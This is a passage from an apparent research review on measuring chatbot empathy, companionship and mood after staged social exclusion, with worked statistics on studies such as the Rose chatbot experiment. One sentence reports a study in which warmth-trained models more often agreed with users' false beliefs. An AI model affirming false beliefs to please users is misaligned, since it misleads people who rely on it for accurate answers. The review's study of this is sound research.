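| Software: emotional reactions (0–2) | 0.32 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Software: interpretations (0–2) | 0.31 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Software: explorations (0–2) | 0.65 | 0.59 | No |
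| GPT-4o's rating of empathy | 4.98 | 4.10 | Yes |

The software scored the chatbots higher than the people for expressing warmth and concern, yet users gave the chatbots lower marks both for empathy in general and for sharing the user's emotions. The low marks for general empathy may be partly due to the question, which asked whether the partner had "genuine" empathy. People who doubt that a machine can mean what it writes will give it a low mark however kind the words are, which fits Seitz's finding that sympathetic lines made chatbots seem less authentic. The question about shared emotions omitted that word, but people who think a chatbot has no emotions are unlikely to say that it shared theirs. The chatbots also scored very low for interpretations, so they may have sounded kind without showing that they had understood.

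Chatbots still got higher ratings for conversation quality once Liu and colleagues took perceived empathy into account, though the study had these ratings only for the later conversations. The advantage was largest when people saw little empathy in their partner. Each extra point of perceived empathy went with a quality rating 0.37 points higher (on a five-point scale) if the partner was human, but only about 0.19 higher if it was a chatbot. People seem to mind an unempathetic person more than an unempathetic chatbot. A good conversation rating therefore can't replace a manipulation check, since people can enjoy talking to a chatbot they don't find empathetic.

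Like users, GPT-4o rated the chatbots as less empathetic on average. But its ratings barely predicted which chatbot conversations people found empathetic (a correlation of 0.06). The EPITOME software did little better, with correlations of 0.19 for emotional reactions, −0.19 for interpretations and −0.17 for explorations. Part of the reason may be that all the chatbots had nearly the same instructions, which left little variation to detect. Even so, experimenters can use software to confirm that two versions of a chatbot differ in their wording, but they have to ask users whether they felt the difference.

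There was no neutral chatbot in this study, so it can't tell us whether the instruction to be empathetic had any effect on users.

### When the neutral chatbot seems warm

A manipulation check can also succeed yet show only a weak contrast between the chatbots. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six difficult factual questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot, which was wrong half the time. They wrote the neutral answers and had the warm chatbot rewrite them, so the facts were the same. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

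After the task, participants rated how warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic the answers were, on a seven-point scale. The warm chatbot averaged 5.66 (with a standard deviation of 1.04) and the neutral one 4.78 (1.24). The difference was highly significant, with t(199) = 5.41 and p < 0.0001. (The t statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment.)

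The effect size is more informative. If the two groups were about the same size, the pooled standard deviation is

s = √[(1.04² + 1.24²) / 2] ≈ 1.14

and so

d = (5.66 − 4.78) / 1.14 ≈ 0.77

This is close to what researchers conventionally call a large effect. But if you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would have rated theirs as warmer about 29% of the time.

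The neutral chatbot's average was also well above 4, the middle of the scale, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that people see chatbots as warm by default. They had given the neutral version no style instructions because GPT-4.1 already seemed fairly neutral to them when it answered factual questions, but participants evidently found it warm. The experiment therefore compared a very warm chatbot with a fairly warm one, and it can't show how either would compare with a cold one.

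People also noticed the warmth much more when asked about it. Only seven of the 199 mentioned it when they explained, in their own words, how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. The warmth may still have influenced them. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version (p = 0.03). The effect was not quite significant when the chatbot was right, or over all the questions together, so this evidence is only suggestive. It does show that a researcher can find an effect even when the contrast is weak.

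The four warmth questions don't measure empathy, though. A chatbot that says "Amazing question!" is friendly and enthusiastic, but it hasn't recognised anything the user is feeling. To find out whether users noticed a chatbot's empathy, an experimenter has to ask them about understanding and concern, as in PETS.

### What a weak check does to a null result

If people's moods are equally good after talking to an empathetic chatbot and a neutral one, the interpretation of this null result depends on the manipulation check, which tests whether users noticed the empathy.

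A null result is real evidence against a benefit if the experiment was large and people noticed a clear difference in empathy. If they noticed no difference, it shows only that these particular sentences made no detectable difference in this setting, which could still be useful to a company choosing between them. Seitz's participants did find the empathetic versions warmer, so I put more weight on the finding that empathy did not raise their trust than on the lack of differences between the coaching chatbots.

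Most experiments fall somewhere in between, and a modest contrast makes a real effect much harder to detect. If mood improves in proportion to perceived warmth, halving the contrast quadruples the number of people needed. Suppose that each extra point of warmth improves mood by 0.2 points, and that mood scores have a standard deviation of 1. The 0.88-point gap in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues would then improve mood by about 0.18 points (d = 0.18), and the researchers would need about 500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this. With a 2-point gap, mood would improve by 0.4 points and they would need only about 100 people in each group.

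Even if users rate the empathetic chatbot as more empathetic, that doesn't prove that empathy caused a benefit. If its replies are also longer or more polite, users may like it for that and rate it higher on everything, including empathy. Researchers can test for this by also asking users to rate something that should be the same in both versions, such as clarity. If the empathetic chatbot scores higher on that too, users may have rated it as more empathetic only because they liked it more.

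Readers need the average rating of each version as well as the p-value, which won't show whether people found the neutral chatbot warm. The wording of the questions also matters, as does whether the researchers scored the replies as well as asking users. Asking about empathy before mood can reveal what the experiment is about, but if the empathy questions come afterwards, people who already feel better may remember the chatbot as kinder than it was. Some researchers avoid both problems by having a separate group judge the two versions beforehand, although judging a chatbot is not the same as being comforted by it.

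If researchers exclude people who "failed" the manipulation check, for example by rating the neutral chatbot as empathetic, they undo the random assignment. The people left in the neutral group are those who did not find the chatbot empathetic, and they may have been in a worse mood to begin with, which would make the empathetic chatbot look better than it is.

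## Measuring companionship and enjoyment

Users who notice that one chatbot is more empathetic than another may still not find it better company. To measure how good a chatbot's company is, researchers have mostly used friendship questionnaires, closeness scales and simple ratings of enjoyment.

### Three ways to score company

Friendship questionnaires separately score the different things a friend does for you. The McGill Friendship Questionnaire, which psychologists wrote for friendships between people, covers six of these functions. The table applies them to the person whose introduction got almost no likes and who then talked with a chatbot for ten minutes.

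| Function | What a high score means | What the person can judge after one chat |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The friend is fun to spend time with | Whether the chat was fun |
| Help | The friend gives practical assistance | Whether the chatbot offered any, such as help with a second post |
| Intimacy | You can tell the friend private things | Whether it felt safe to talk about being ignored |
| Reliability | The friend will stay loyal when things go badly | Almost nothing |
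| Validation | The friend makes you feel capable and worthwhile | Whether the replies were encouraging |
| Emotional security | The friend is a comfort when you are worried or upset | Whether the replies were comforting this time |

People who rate a chatbot's reliability after a single chat are mostly guessing, so a higher rating for the empathetic chatbot may only show that they like it more.

The separate scores also matter because an average can hide an effect. If an empathetic chatbot scores a full point higher than the neutral one for company and the same on the other five functions, its average is only 0.17 points higher. But testing all six functions makes a false positive more likely. If the two chatbots are equally good and the six scores are independent, there is a 26% probability that at least one score will show a statistically significant difference by chance. Experimenters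 can avoid this by saying in advance which function they expect to change.

Closeness scales are much shorter. The best-known one shows seven pairs of circles, labelled "self" and "other", that overlap by increasing amounts, and people pick the pair that looks most like their relationship. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require them to decide whether a chatbot can be a friend. But it doesn't show why they feel close or whether they are glad of it. Someone who regrets telling a chatbot a secret might still pick a large overlap.

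Enjoyment ratings are the simplest measure, and people can give them accurately after five minutes. But people can enjoy a quiz or a card game without feeling they had company. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, people rated chatbot conversations highly even when they saw little empathy in them.

All three measures leave out aspects of close relationships that *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) discusses. The article, in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, compares chatbots with the findings of more than fifty years of research on close relationships. It describes several features that relationships with chatbots share with close human ones. People and chatbots influence each other, they can talk often and about many things, and people can experience a chatbot's replies as supportive. But chatbots make only superficial requests of their users, so people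 miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them. The article also warns that relationships with chatbots may reinforce undesirable behaviour.

The six functions in the table cover only what a friend does for you, not what you do for the friend, so a chatbot that never needs anything can get the maximum score. A high validation score is also ambiguous. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and a user might well experience that agreement as support.

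This is a serious objection to equating a chatbot's friendship score with a person's. It matters less when comparing an empathetic chatbot with a neutral one, because neither asks anything of the user. The empathetic one can still be better company, in the narrower sense that the questionnaires measure.

### Caring about the user, or just being emotional

One of the first controlled tests used a computer character in a card game. In *Computers that care*, Brave, Nass and Hutchinson (2005) independently varied whether the character expressed emotion about its own situation and whether it expressed empathetic emotion about the user's. For example, the first might be pleasure at its own good hand, and the second might be pleasure at the user's. The experiment had 96 participants and also varied gender, making eight groups of 12.

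People rated the empathetic character as more likeable, trustworthy and caring, and felt more supported by it. The character's expressions of emotion about its own situation had no such effect.

The second result makes the first much more convincing. An empathetic character is also livelier than a blank one, and people might like it for that alone. If so, they should also have preferred the character that was emotional about itself. The design also uses its participants efficiently, since all 96 contribute to the comparison of empathy with no empathy (48 people against 48), whether or not their character was also emotional about itself.

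You can like, trust and feel supported by a bank clerk without wanting their company, so these outcomes don't quite measure companionship. The character was also "embodied", meaning it had a visible form, so the result may not carry over to text.

*Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (Skowron, Rank and colleagues, 2014) summarises three earlier experiments with a text chatbot called Affect Listener and adds two new ones. In one of the earlier experiments, the chatbot had a positive, negative or neutral manner. Participants had three seven-minute conversations and knew that they were talking to a machine. The chatbot's manner significantly affected how much they enjoyed chatting and how much emotional connection they felt. It also affected their own emotions as expected, with the positive chatbot making people feel more positive.

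The experiment shows that a text chatbot's emotional tone can change users' enjoyment and sense of connection within minutes. But a positive tone is not the same as empathy, so the experiment leaves open whether responding to the user's feelings adds anything.

Another of the earlier experiments suggests that enjoyment is a fairly easy measure to score well on. Participants had two five-minute chats, each time believing they were talking to a program, but sometimes a hidden human operator wrote the replies (a Wizard of Oz design). The program matched the operator on enjoyment, realism and emotional connection, even though it was far cruder than any current language model. A short chat therefore probably gives people little chance to notice a partner's limitations. Participants may also have judged the operator less strictly because they expected a machine.

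The two new experiments raise a related doubt about the ratings. In the first, the roles researchers gave the system and the participant changed how people evaluated the system. The same chatbot might get different scores when introduced as a companion than as an assistant, so experimenters have to introduce the empathetic and neutral versions in the same way. In the second, the chatbot partly excluded a participant from a three-way conversation, but people did not rate it significantly worse, and their emotional reactions did not differ significantly.

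People should rate a chatbot lower when it leaves them out of a conversation. Perhaps the ratings didn't fall because the exclusion was too mild, because people don't much mind being ignored by a machine, or because the ratings were too insensitive to detect the difference. If insensitive ratings were the reason, companionship scales in general may have the same problem, and we can't rely on a scale that misses the effect of being ignored to measure the effect of a chatbot's kindness.

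### A robot that took sides at chess

The experiments that come closest to a direct measure of companionship used a robot. Two people played chess against each other while the robot commented on their moves through speech and facial expressions. It was empathetic towards one player and neutral towards the other. *Using Empathy to Improve Human-Robot Relationships* (Pereira, Leite and colleagues, 2010) reports a pilot study in which players who received empathy saw the robot more as a friend. *Why Can't We Be Friends?* (Leite, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2010) reports a later experiment with 40 participants, in which the players who received empathy again rated the robot higher for companionship.

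Having one robot treat two players differently in the same game meant that a mechanical fault or a noisy room would have affected both equally. The robot also spoke to both players, so the one it treated neutrally was not sitting in silence.

But the neutral player also watched the robot be kind to their opponent. A player who gets a flat comment after a bad move, when the opponent's last mistake drew sympathy, might reasonably conclude that the robot has a favourite. The gap in companionship ratings could come from one player enjoying the empathy, the other feeling snubbed, or both, and the design cannot separate these. A person talking alone to a neutral chatbot has no such comparison to make. Researchers could test how much the favouritism mattered by adding games in which the robot is neutral to both players. If the neutral player's ratings are higher in those games, some of the original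 gap came from feeling snubbed.

The two players in each game also affected each other's experience. A good move by one player hurts the other, and a player who loses badly may rate everything less generously. The 40 people in 20 games provide somewhat less information than 40 people who never met, so an analysis should treat the two players in each game as a pair.

The sample was also small. With 20 players on each side, a difference has to reach about d = 0.64 to be statistically significant. The group's 2013 analysis had only 31 participants. If these are the original 40 with nine missing, the comparison could be affected by which side of the board those nine sat on.

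The 2010 result concerned companionship and is not evidence about all six functions of friendship. A robot that sympathises when a player loses a bishop could easily be better company, but it has had little opportunity to show that it is reliable or can keep a secret.

### Warm replies and deep questions

The best evidence on closeness with current chatbots comes from two experiments in Italy, reported in *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026). Both compared a "relational" chatbot, instructed to be warm, empathetic and human-like, with a "non-relational" one that kept to facts and tasks and avoided emotional language.

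In the first experiment, 163 people had an eight-minute text conversation about whatever they liked. A third version of the chatbot had no special instructions about style. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that participants rated the relational chatbot higher than both of the others on almost every measure. They felt closer to it, were more satisfied with the conversation, and thought it more empathetic and more capable of feeling emotions. They also reported a greater sense of belonging and of "meaningful existence", the feeling that one's presence matters. Researchers who study social exclusion also use these last two measures, because being ignored lowers both.

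The default version scored about the same as the non-relational one. If the non-relational chatbot had been unusually cold, it should have scored below the default. The relational chatbot therefore seems to have gained its advantage by being better than an ordinary chatbot, rather than because the neutral one was unpleasant. The chess experiments could not establish this about their robot. With about 54 people per version, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the default and non-relational chatbots.

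What counts as an ordinary chatbot also changes. Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have moved towards a more relational style. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues found even a chatbot with no style instructions fairly warm. An experiment that used a more recent chatbot as its default could find a smaller gap between it and an empathetic one.

The second experiment had 158 participants and dropped the default version. It varied the depth of the conversation as well as the style of the replies. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones adapted from the Fast Friends procedure. In the original procedure, two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions, and they usually end up feeling closer than strangers who make small talk.

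| | Warm, empathetic replies | Factual replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal questions** | Relational, deep | Non-relational, deep |
| **Small talk** | Relational, shallow | Non-relational, shallow |

In the first experiment people could talk about anything, so a warm chatbot may have drawn them into more personal subjects, and the subjects themselves might have created the closeness. In the second experiment the chatbot asked the questions, so the researchers could keep the depth of the topics constant and change only the replies.

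The relational style again produced more closeness and satisfaction. The depth of the questions mattered less. Personal questions led people to open up more, but they increased closeness only indirectly, through what people disclosed and how they felt the chatbot responded.

None of these experiments was large. The table shows the smallest difference, in units of d, that would be significant in an ordinary two-group test at each group size.

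| Experiment | People compared | Smallest significant d |
|---|---|---|
| Brave and colleagues, card game | 48 and 48 | 0.41 |
| Leite and colleagues, chess | 20 and 20 | 0.64 |
| Telari and colleagues, first experiment | about 54 and 54 | 0.38 |
| Telari and colleagues, second experiment | about 79 and 79 | 0.31 |

The significant gains in closeness that Telari and colleagues observed must therefore have been at least 0.3 to 0.4, a small-to-medium effect or larger. Small experiments tend to overestimate effects, but the second experiment replicated the first, so luck is much less likely to explain the whole effect.

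Each participant had only one short conversation, and most participants were young adults. Feeling a greater sense of belonging straight after eight minutes of friendly chat is very different from being less lonely.

### Does feeling understood create the closeness?

Telari and colleagues draw on research on human relationships to explain their results. In an influential account of intimacy, closeness grows when one person reveals something personal and the other responds in a way that makes the first person feel understood, validated and cared for. Psychologists call this feeling perceived responsiveness.

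The three parts are easy to tell apart in a reply to the person whose post was ignored. "You expected at least a few people to say hello" shows understanding. "Anyone would be put out by that" validates the reaction. "I hope the rest of your day goes better" expresses care. Perceived responsiveness overlaps with perceived empathy, but it's specifically about how the partner treats something you revealed. A chatbot can sound very kind while ignoring what you said, and its kindness should then do little to raise perceived responsiveness.

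To test this explanation, Telari and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate steps. In the second experiment the proposed chain was:

deeper questions → more self-disclosure → more perceived responsiveness → more closeness

The analysis estimates the strength of each arrow with a regression and multiplies the three numbers together, as in the calculation with Seitz's ratings of warmth and trust. The product, called the indirect effect, was positive.

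The difficulty is the same as with Seitz's ratings. The experimenters randomly assigned people to deep or shallow questions, but they did not randomize whether people then felt understood.

Here is an example of how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that some people are more sociable than others. Sociable people disclose more, find every partner more responsive and feel closer to everyone. Suppose also that deep questions raise disclosure by 1 point and have no other effect at all:

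disclosure = depth + sociability + noise

responsiveness = sociability + noise

closeness = sociability + noise

Depth is 1 for deep questions and 0 for shallow ones, and sociability and each noise term have a standard deviation of 1. In this imaginary world, deep questions do nothing for closeness, and neither does responsiveness. Yet with enough participants, the mediation analysis would find:

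- depth → disclosure: 1
- disclosure → responsiveness: 0.5
- responsiveness → closeness: 0.33
- the whole chain: 1 × 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.17

So it would show an indirect effect of about 0.17 points when the true effect is zero. The other paths from depth to closeness in the analysis would add up to −0.17 and cancel it out, but a reader who looked only at the chain would miss that.

Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring sociability and adjusting for it, but people differ in many ways that nobody measures. The questionnaire creates a similar problem, because when people rate responsiveness and closeness one after the other, a general liking for the chatbot can raise both scores.

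The evidence that the style of the replies affects closeness is much stronger, because the researchers randomized the style. In both experiments, people randomly assigned to the relational chatbot felt closer to it, and differences in sociability can't easily explain that. It is still unclear which part of the relational style caused this, because the chatbot's instructions asked for warmth, empathy and a human-like manner together. In the first experiment, people found it more human-like as well as more empathetic, so the human-likeness may have made them feel closer.

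People may also feel closer to a partner who reveals things about itself. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized experiments with 492 people, using a text version of the Fast Friends procedure. Participants felt closer to an AI than to a human partner after emotional conversations, provided the researchers had labelled the AI as human. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the closeness partly to the AI's self-disclosure. A chatbot instructed to be human-like might also talk about itself more than a factual one, and experimenters could check this in the saved conversations.

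A direct test of responsiveness would have to vary it while keeping warmth constant. One group could get warm replies to their own messages, and another could get equally warm replies written for someone else's messages. If closeness comes from feeling understood, the second group should feel much less close. The robot videos of Cramer and colleagues point in this direction, since viewers trusted a robot less when its response clashed with the person's feelings. But the viewers were watching someone else's conversation and rated trust, not closeness.

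The responsiveness explanation is plausible and fits what psychologists know about people. The mediation analysis adds only a little support, because it would probably give much the same result if some people were just easier to befriend.

### More empathetic, but no more pleasant

In a study of attitudes towards refugees, the chatbot that people found more empathetic was not the one they found more pleasant. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short conversations with a chatbot could change those attitudes. The first experiment had 554 participants in the UK. Of these, 458 talked to one of five chatbots, all running on the same open-weight model from OpenAI, and the rest read a flyer. Those who talked to a chatbot knew that it was a language model.

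The empathetic chatbot invited people to imagine what refugees go through and acknowledged their feelings in a warm tone. The neutral one talked with them about whether they preferred cats or dogs. Of the three others, one corrected misconceptions, one interviewed people about their views, and one led them through a role-play as a refugee. Afterwards, participants rated how empathetic the interaction was and how much pleasure it gave them, each on one slider from 0 to 100.

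| Chatbot | Empathy | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (cats and dogs) | 40.4 | 45.8 |
| Interview | 48.4 | 42.2 |
| Correcting misconceptions | 55.0 | 42.9 |
| Empathetic | 61.7 | 40.8 |
| Role-play | 70.3 | 43.1 |

People rated the empathetic chatbot 21 points higher for empathy than the neutral one (p < 0.001, d about 0.8). They rated it 5 points lower for pleasure, but this difference was not significant. The published p-value is 1.000 after a correction for multiple tests, which raises p-values, and would be about 0.22 without it. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points lower to 3 points higher, so a large gain in pleasure seems unlikely.

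A large gain in perceived empathy can therefore come with no gain in enjoyment. But the two chatbots discussed different topics, and thinking about people who have fled their homes is sadder than discussing pets. Empathy might have made the conversation about refugees more pleasant than it would otherwise have been. Testing this would have required an unempathetic chatbot that discussed refugees in the same way. The conversations also differed in length, with six rounds for the empathetic chatbot and four for the neutral one.

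The topic probably affected the empathy ratings too. Participants rated how empathetic "the interaction" was, and a conversation about other people's suffering might seem empathetic even if the chatbot showed no special concern for the user. Even the chatbot that corrected people's misconceptions scored about 15 points higher than the one that chatted about pets (p = 0.001), although it was also instructed to be an empathetic guide. These scores may partly reflect empathy for refugees rather than the perceived empathy toward the user that matters for companionship.

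Enjoyment was also a poor measure of whether a conversation had any effect. The role-play chatbot was no more enjoyable than the others, but it increased people's stated support for refugees by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale compared with the neutral chatbot, while the empathetic chatbot increased it by 3.6 points. Similarly, someone who has been ignored by a group might enjoy talking about it less than talking about cats, but still be glad afterwards that they had someone to tell.

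## Measuring mood after social exclusion

A test of whether a chatbot improves mood works best if something has just lowered participants' mood, because people who already feel fine have little use for comfort. Social exclusion suits this purpose because researchers can stage a mild version on a computer in a few minutes. Most of what psychologists know about exclusion comes from staged versions. In *Ostracism in Everyday Life*, Büttner, Ren and colleagues (2025) had 323 people report episodes of being ignored or excluded in their daily lives, and they describe this work as one of the first investigations of real-life exclusion.

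### Two ways to stage an exclusion

The usual method since 2000 has been Cyberball, an online game of catch. Participants think they are playing with two or more other people, but a program controls the other players. In one version, everyone gets the ball equally often. In the other, the participant gets it twice at the start, and then the others throw it only to each other without explaining why.

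*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 Cyberball experiments with 11,869 participants. Excluded and included players differed by an average of more than 1.4 standard deviations (d > 1.4). At that size, a randomly chosen excluded player would be worse off than a randomly chosen included one about 84 times in 100. The average covers many outcomes, from self-reported anger to the money people share in economic games. The difference appeared regardless of players' age, sex or country, or the length of the game.

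In many of these experiments, participants answered questions about four needs that exclusion threatens. The person whose introduction got almost no likes may feel like an outsider (belonging), wonder what was wrong with the introduction (self-esteem), realise that nothing they do will make the others click "like" (control), and suspect that the group would be the same without them (meaningful existence). Mood is a separate outcome, because someone can cheer up over a joke and still feel like an outsider. An experiment that measures only mood can therefore miss much of the harm exclusion does and much of what comfort might repair.

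Kipling Williams, a psychologist who introduced Cyberball with colleagues, distinguishes the immediate hurt of exclusion from a later stage in which people think about what happened and try to cope. A chatbot that asks how it went is talking to people in the coping stage, so its success depends partly on how much they still hurt by then. Experimenters could not ethically produce the third stage, resignation, because it follows months or years of exclusion.

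Much of the effect of exclusion seems to persist. Hartgerink and colleagues found that the time since exclusion did not predict the size of its effect on each experiment's last measure, though they had to estimate that time from the number of questions in between. In an experiment reported in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, the effect on mood persisted after a debriefing meant to remove it, and excluded participants still reported a more negative impact than included ones several hours after leaving the laboratory. People who get no comfort may therefore not recover fully by the end of a short session, which leaves room for a chatbot to improve their mood.

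*Cyberostracism* points out that Cyberball has little in common with being ignored on social media. Ostracism Online was designed to be closer to that experience. Participants choose an avatar and write a short introduction, which appears on a group page beside those of other members, who are also scripted. Everyone can "like" everyone else, and the script sets how many likes the participant gets. Its designers found that it affected mood and the four needs in much the same way as Cyberball. Researchers still use it, for example with 73 people in *Investigating social exclusion, affect and emotion regulation in young people* (Engelskirchen, Asbrand and Tuschen-Caffier, 2025).

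Cyberball and Ostracism Online may hurt in slightly different ways. Cyberball players have done nothing the others could object to, but Ostracism Online participants have written an introduction and can easily take the lack of likes as a judgment of it. A kind word about the introduction might therefore help after Ostracism Online but make no sense after Cyberball.

### Messaging a stranger or playing Tetris

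Before anyone tried a chatbot, *Logging on, Bouncing Back* (Gross, 2009) tested whether chatting online with a human stranger helps people recover from social exclusion. The final sample had 60 young adults (average age 18) and 50 adolescents (average age 12.5). They played Cyberball and rated their self-esteem and 21 emotions. Then they spent 12 minutes either instant messaging with a stranger of the same age and the other sex or playing Tetris alone. The excluded players then repeated the ratings.

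The game had its intended effect. On a scale from −7 to 7, self-esteem fell by about a point among excluded players and did not change reliably among included ones. Excluded players also felt sadder, more ashamed and angrier. The difference in sadness was roughly d = 0.7, about half the average effect across all the outcomes that Hartgerink and colleagues pooled.

Gross predicted each person's final score from their score just after the game, then checked whether their actual score was above or below the prediction. Among both adolescents and young adults, excluded players who had messaged a stranger recovered more self-esteem than those who had played Tetris, and felt more accepted, respected and valued. But messaging reduced sadness and anger more than Tetris did only among the adolescents. The young adults' negative feelings hardly eased after either activity.

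It isn't clear why. The young adults exchanged about twice as many messages as the adolescents, and Gross suggests that the adolescents' simpler chats may have helped them more. The two groups also differed in ethnic background and may have reacted differently to Tetris.

De Gennaro and colleagues cite Gross's experiment as evidence that messaging a stranger improves self-esteem and mood after exclusion. Their participants were 24 on average, so Gross's young adults are the better comparison. In that group, talking to a real person restored self-esteem but relieved bad feelings no more than a puzzle game did. A chatbot that relieved those feelings more than a game would therefore have an effect that the human strangers did not.

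### The experiment with Rose

De Gennaro and colleagues recruited 133 people through a subject pool at University College London and lost the data of five to technical faults, which left 128, of whom 94 were women. Participants came to the laboratory one at a time and heard that the study was about social media profiles. The session had five steps:

1. Participants rated their mood on ten items.
2. They made a profile and joined a group page with six other "students". Their profile received one like, while the others received four on average. A pop-up announced each like by name.
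3. They rated their mood on the same ten items again.
4. The experimenters randomly assigned 64 people to talk to Rose and 64 to fill in an interactive questionnaire. Both asked the same eight questions about the group page.
5. Everyone answered one question, "How do you feel at this particular moment?", on a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive).

Rose was a chatbot that appeared as an animated woman. She spoke in a synthetic voice with matching lip movements and blinked every few seconds. She opened with small talk, saying she was a chatbot who could sing and dance. Participants mostly answered by choosing from menus, so she was unlikely to misunderstand them.

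Her sympathetic replies depended on participants' answers. She told people who said they felt excluded, "Oh, what a pity! I can't tell you how sorry I am." She told people who thought the others had not liked their introduction that she was sorry, that they should not take it personally, and that the other participants had surely been distracted. On the questionnaire, the same answers produced "Thank you for your feedback" and "Thank you for letting us know."

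### Did the exclusion lower mood?

Participants rated five positive and five negative feelings from 1 to 5, so each total could range from 5 to 25. The mean positive total fell from 16.80 (standard deviation 3.45) to 13.97 (4.46), and the mean negative total rose from 6.89 (2.63) to 8.33 (3.42). Both changes were highly significant, and neither differed between people who later met Rose and those who did not.

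Using the pooled standard deviation, the effect sizes are

positive: (16.80 − 13.97) / 3.99 ≈ 0.71

negative: (8.33 − 6.89) / 3.05 ≈ 0.47

De Gennaro and colleagues report d values of 0.80 and 0.42 because they divided the average change by the spread of people's individual changes instead of the spread of their scores. Either method is acceptable, but the confidence intervals they print, 0.46 to 0.96 and 0.22 to 0.72, are centred on 0.71 and 0.47, so they belong to the other version of d. This error doesn't change the conclusion, since mood clearly got worse.

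It is less clear why mood got worse. The five positive items (alert, inspired, determined, attentive and active) describe energy more than happiness, and a few minutes of reading strangers' introductions could reduce all five in someone who had not been excluded. The negative items (upset, hostile, ashamed, nervous and afraid) fit exclusion better, but they stayed close to the minimum, rising from an average of 1.4 to 1.7 per item on a five-point scale. Gross could show that included players' self-esteem did not fall, but De Gennaro and colleagues had no included group, so they cannot separate the effect of being left out from the effect of doing the task.

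The exclusion was also mild. When asked whether they felt ignored or excluded, 34 people said not at all, 72 said slightly, 20 said excluded and 2 said extremely excluded. When asked how they had felt about themselves during the task, 37 said good or very good and only 17 said bad or very bad. De Gennaro and colleagues make the fair reply that people usually rate themselves more favourably than this, but the experiment still involved a small disappointment, so it provides little evidence about comforting somebody in real distress.

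### How much difference Rose made

After step 4, the average mood rating was 3.77 (standard deviation 0.89) among people who had talked to Rose and 3.45 (0.82) among those who had filled in the questionnaire (t(126) = 2.08, p = 0.040).

With equal groups, the pooled standard deviation is

s = √[(0.89² + 0.82²) / 2] ≈ 0.86

and the effect size is

d = (3.77 − 3.45) / 0.86 ≈ 0.37

which matches the published value and lies between small and medium. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had talked to Rose would be in the better mood about 60% of the time. That figure splits ties evenly, and ties are common on a seven-point scale. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the Rose user would be in the better mood about 44 times in 100, the questionnaire user about 25 times, and the two would give the same answer about 31 times.

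Everyone chose a whole number on a seven-point scale, so given the averages, the 64 Rose users' scores must add up to 241 and the other 64 people's to 221. Rose would produce this 20-point difference in totals if it raised 20 people's mood by one point each and had no effect on the other 44.

The total is so small that if a single Rose user had answered two points lower, p would have been above 0.05. The finding may still be true, but whether it is "significant" gives very little information here.

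The confidence interval is more informative. A standard approximation for the standard error of d is

SE = √[ (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂)) ]

With 64 people in each group and d = 0.37, the standard error is about 0.178. The 95% interval is d plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.02 to 0.72, which matches the published interval. At the low end, the Rose user would be in the better mood in 51 of 100 pairs, a difference too small to notice. At the high end, it would be 69 of 100, which would be impressive for a few scripted sentences. De Gennaro and colleagues fairly describe the range as "non-negative to large".

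Both averages are below 4, the middle of the scale. The Rose users' average was 0.23 points below it, a statistically significant difference (p about 0.04). People felt less bad after talking to Rose than after a questionnaire, but they were still in a slightly bad mood on average.

### The people who felt excluded

De Gennaro and colleagues repeated the comparison without the 34 participants who had said they did not feel excluded at all, since Rose could hardly comfort people who did not feel left out. Among the other 94, the averages were 3.62 with Rose and 3.30 with the questionnaire (t(92) = 2.04, p = 0.044, d = 0.42). The researchers give a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.71 and conclude that the effect is "small to large".

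That interval cannot be right. With a p-value just under 0.05, the lower bound of the 95% interval would be just above zero, not 0.13. An effect of 0.42 with that interval would have a p-value of about 0.005.

The formula for the standard error shows what probably happened. If the 94 people were split evenly, there were 47 in each group and

SE = √[ 94 / (47 × 47) + 0.42² / (2 × 94) ] ≈ 0.209

which gives an interval from about 0.01 to 0.83. The published one appears if you enter 94 as the size of each group, as though there had been 188 people. The correct interval is about 40% wider and almost touches zero, so the subgroup is no firmer evidence than the full sample.

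Selecting people by how excluded they said they felt can also undo the random assignment. The question about feeling excluded was one of the eight in step 4, so one group answered it to Rose and the other on a questionnaire. Some people may have been more or less willing to admit to a friendly animated face that they felt left out. The same problem affects another check, in which de Gennaro and colleagues kept all 128 people and adjusted statistically for how excluded they felt (p = 0.032).

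*Beyond Attention* (2025), a study of people whom a robot left out, supports the idea behind the subgroup. It found that exclusion did not automatically harm mood, and concluded that the effect depends on whether people perceive the exclusion. Its mediation analysis found that exclusion affected people's needs through the feeling of being excluded, but did not find the same for changes in mood. This calls for caution because mood is the only outcome Rose's experiment measured.

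Based on the published averages, the 34 people who did not feel excluded ended with an average mood of about 4.0, compared with about 3.5 for the 94 who did. Talking to Rose was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, a little over half that difference. The comparison is rough because people who aren't bothered by a lack of likes may be more cheerful in general.

### What the design leaves open

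The control group had no chatbot, face or voice, so the result does not show that Rose's empathy helped. De Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat the "empathetic chatbot" as a single package and expect the effect to be smaller when compared with a chatbot that doesn't try to comfort people.

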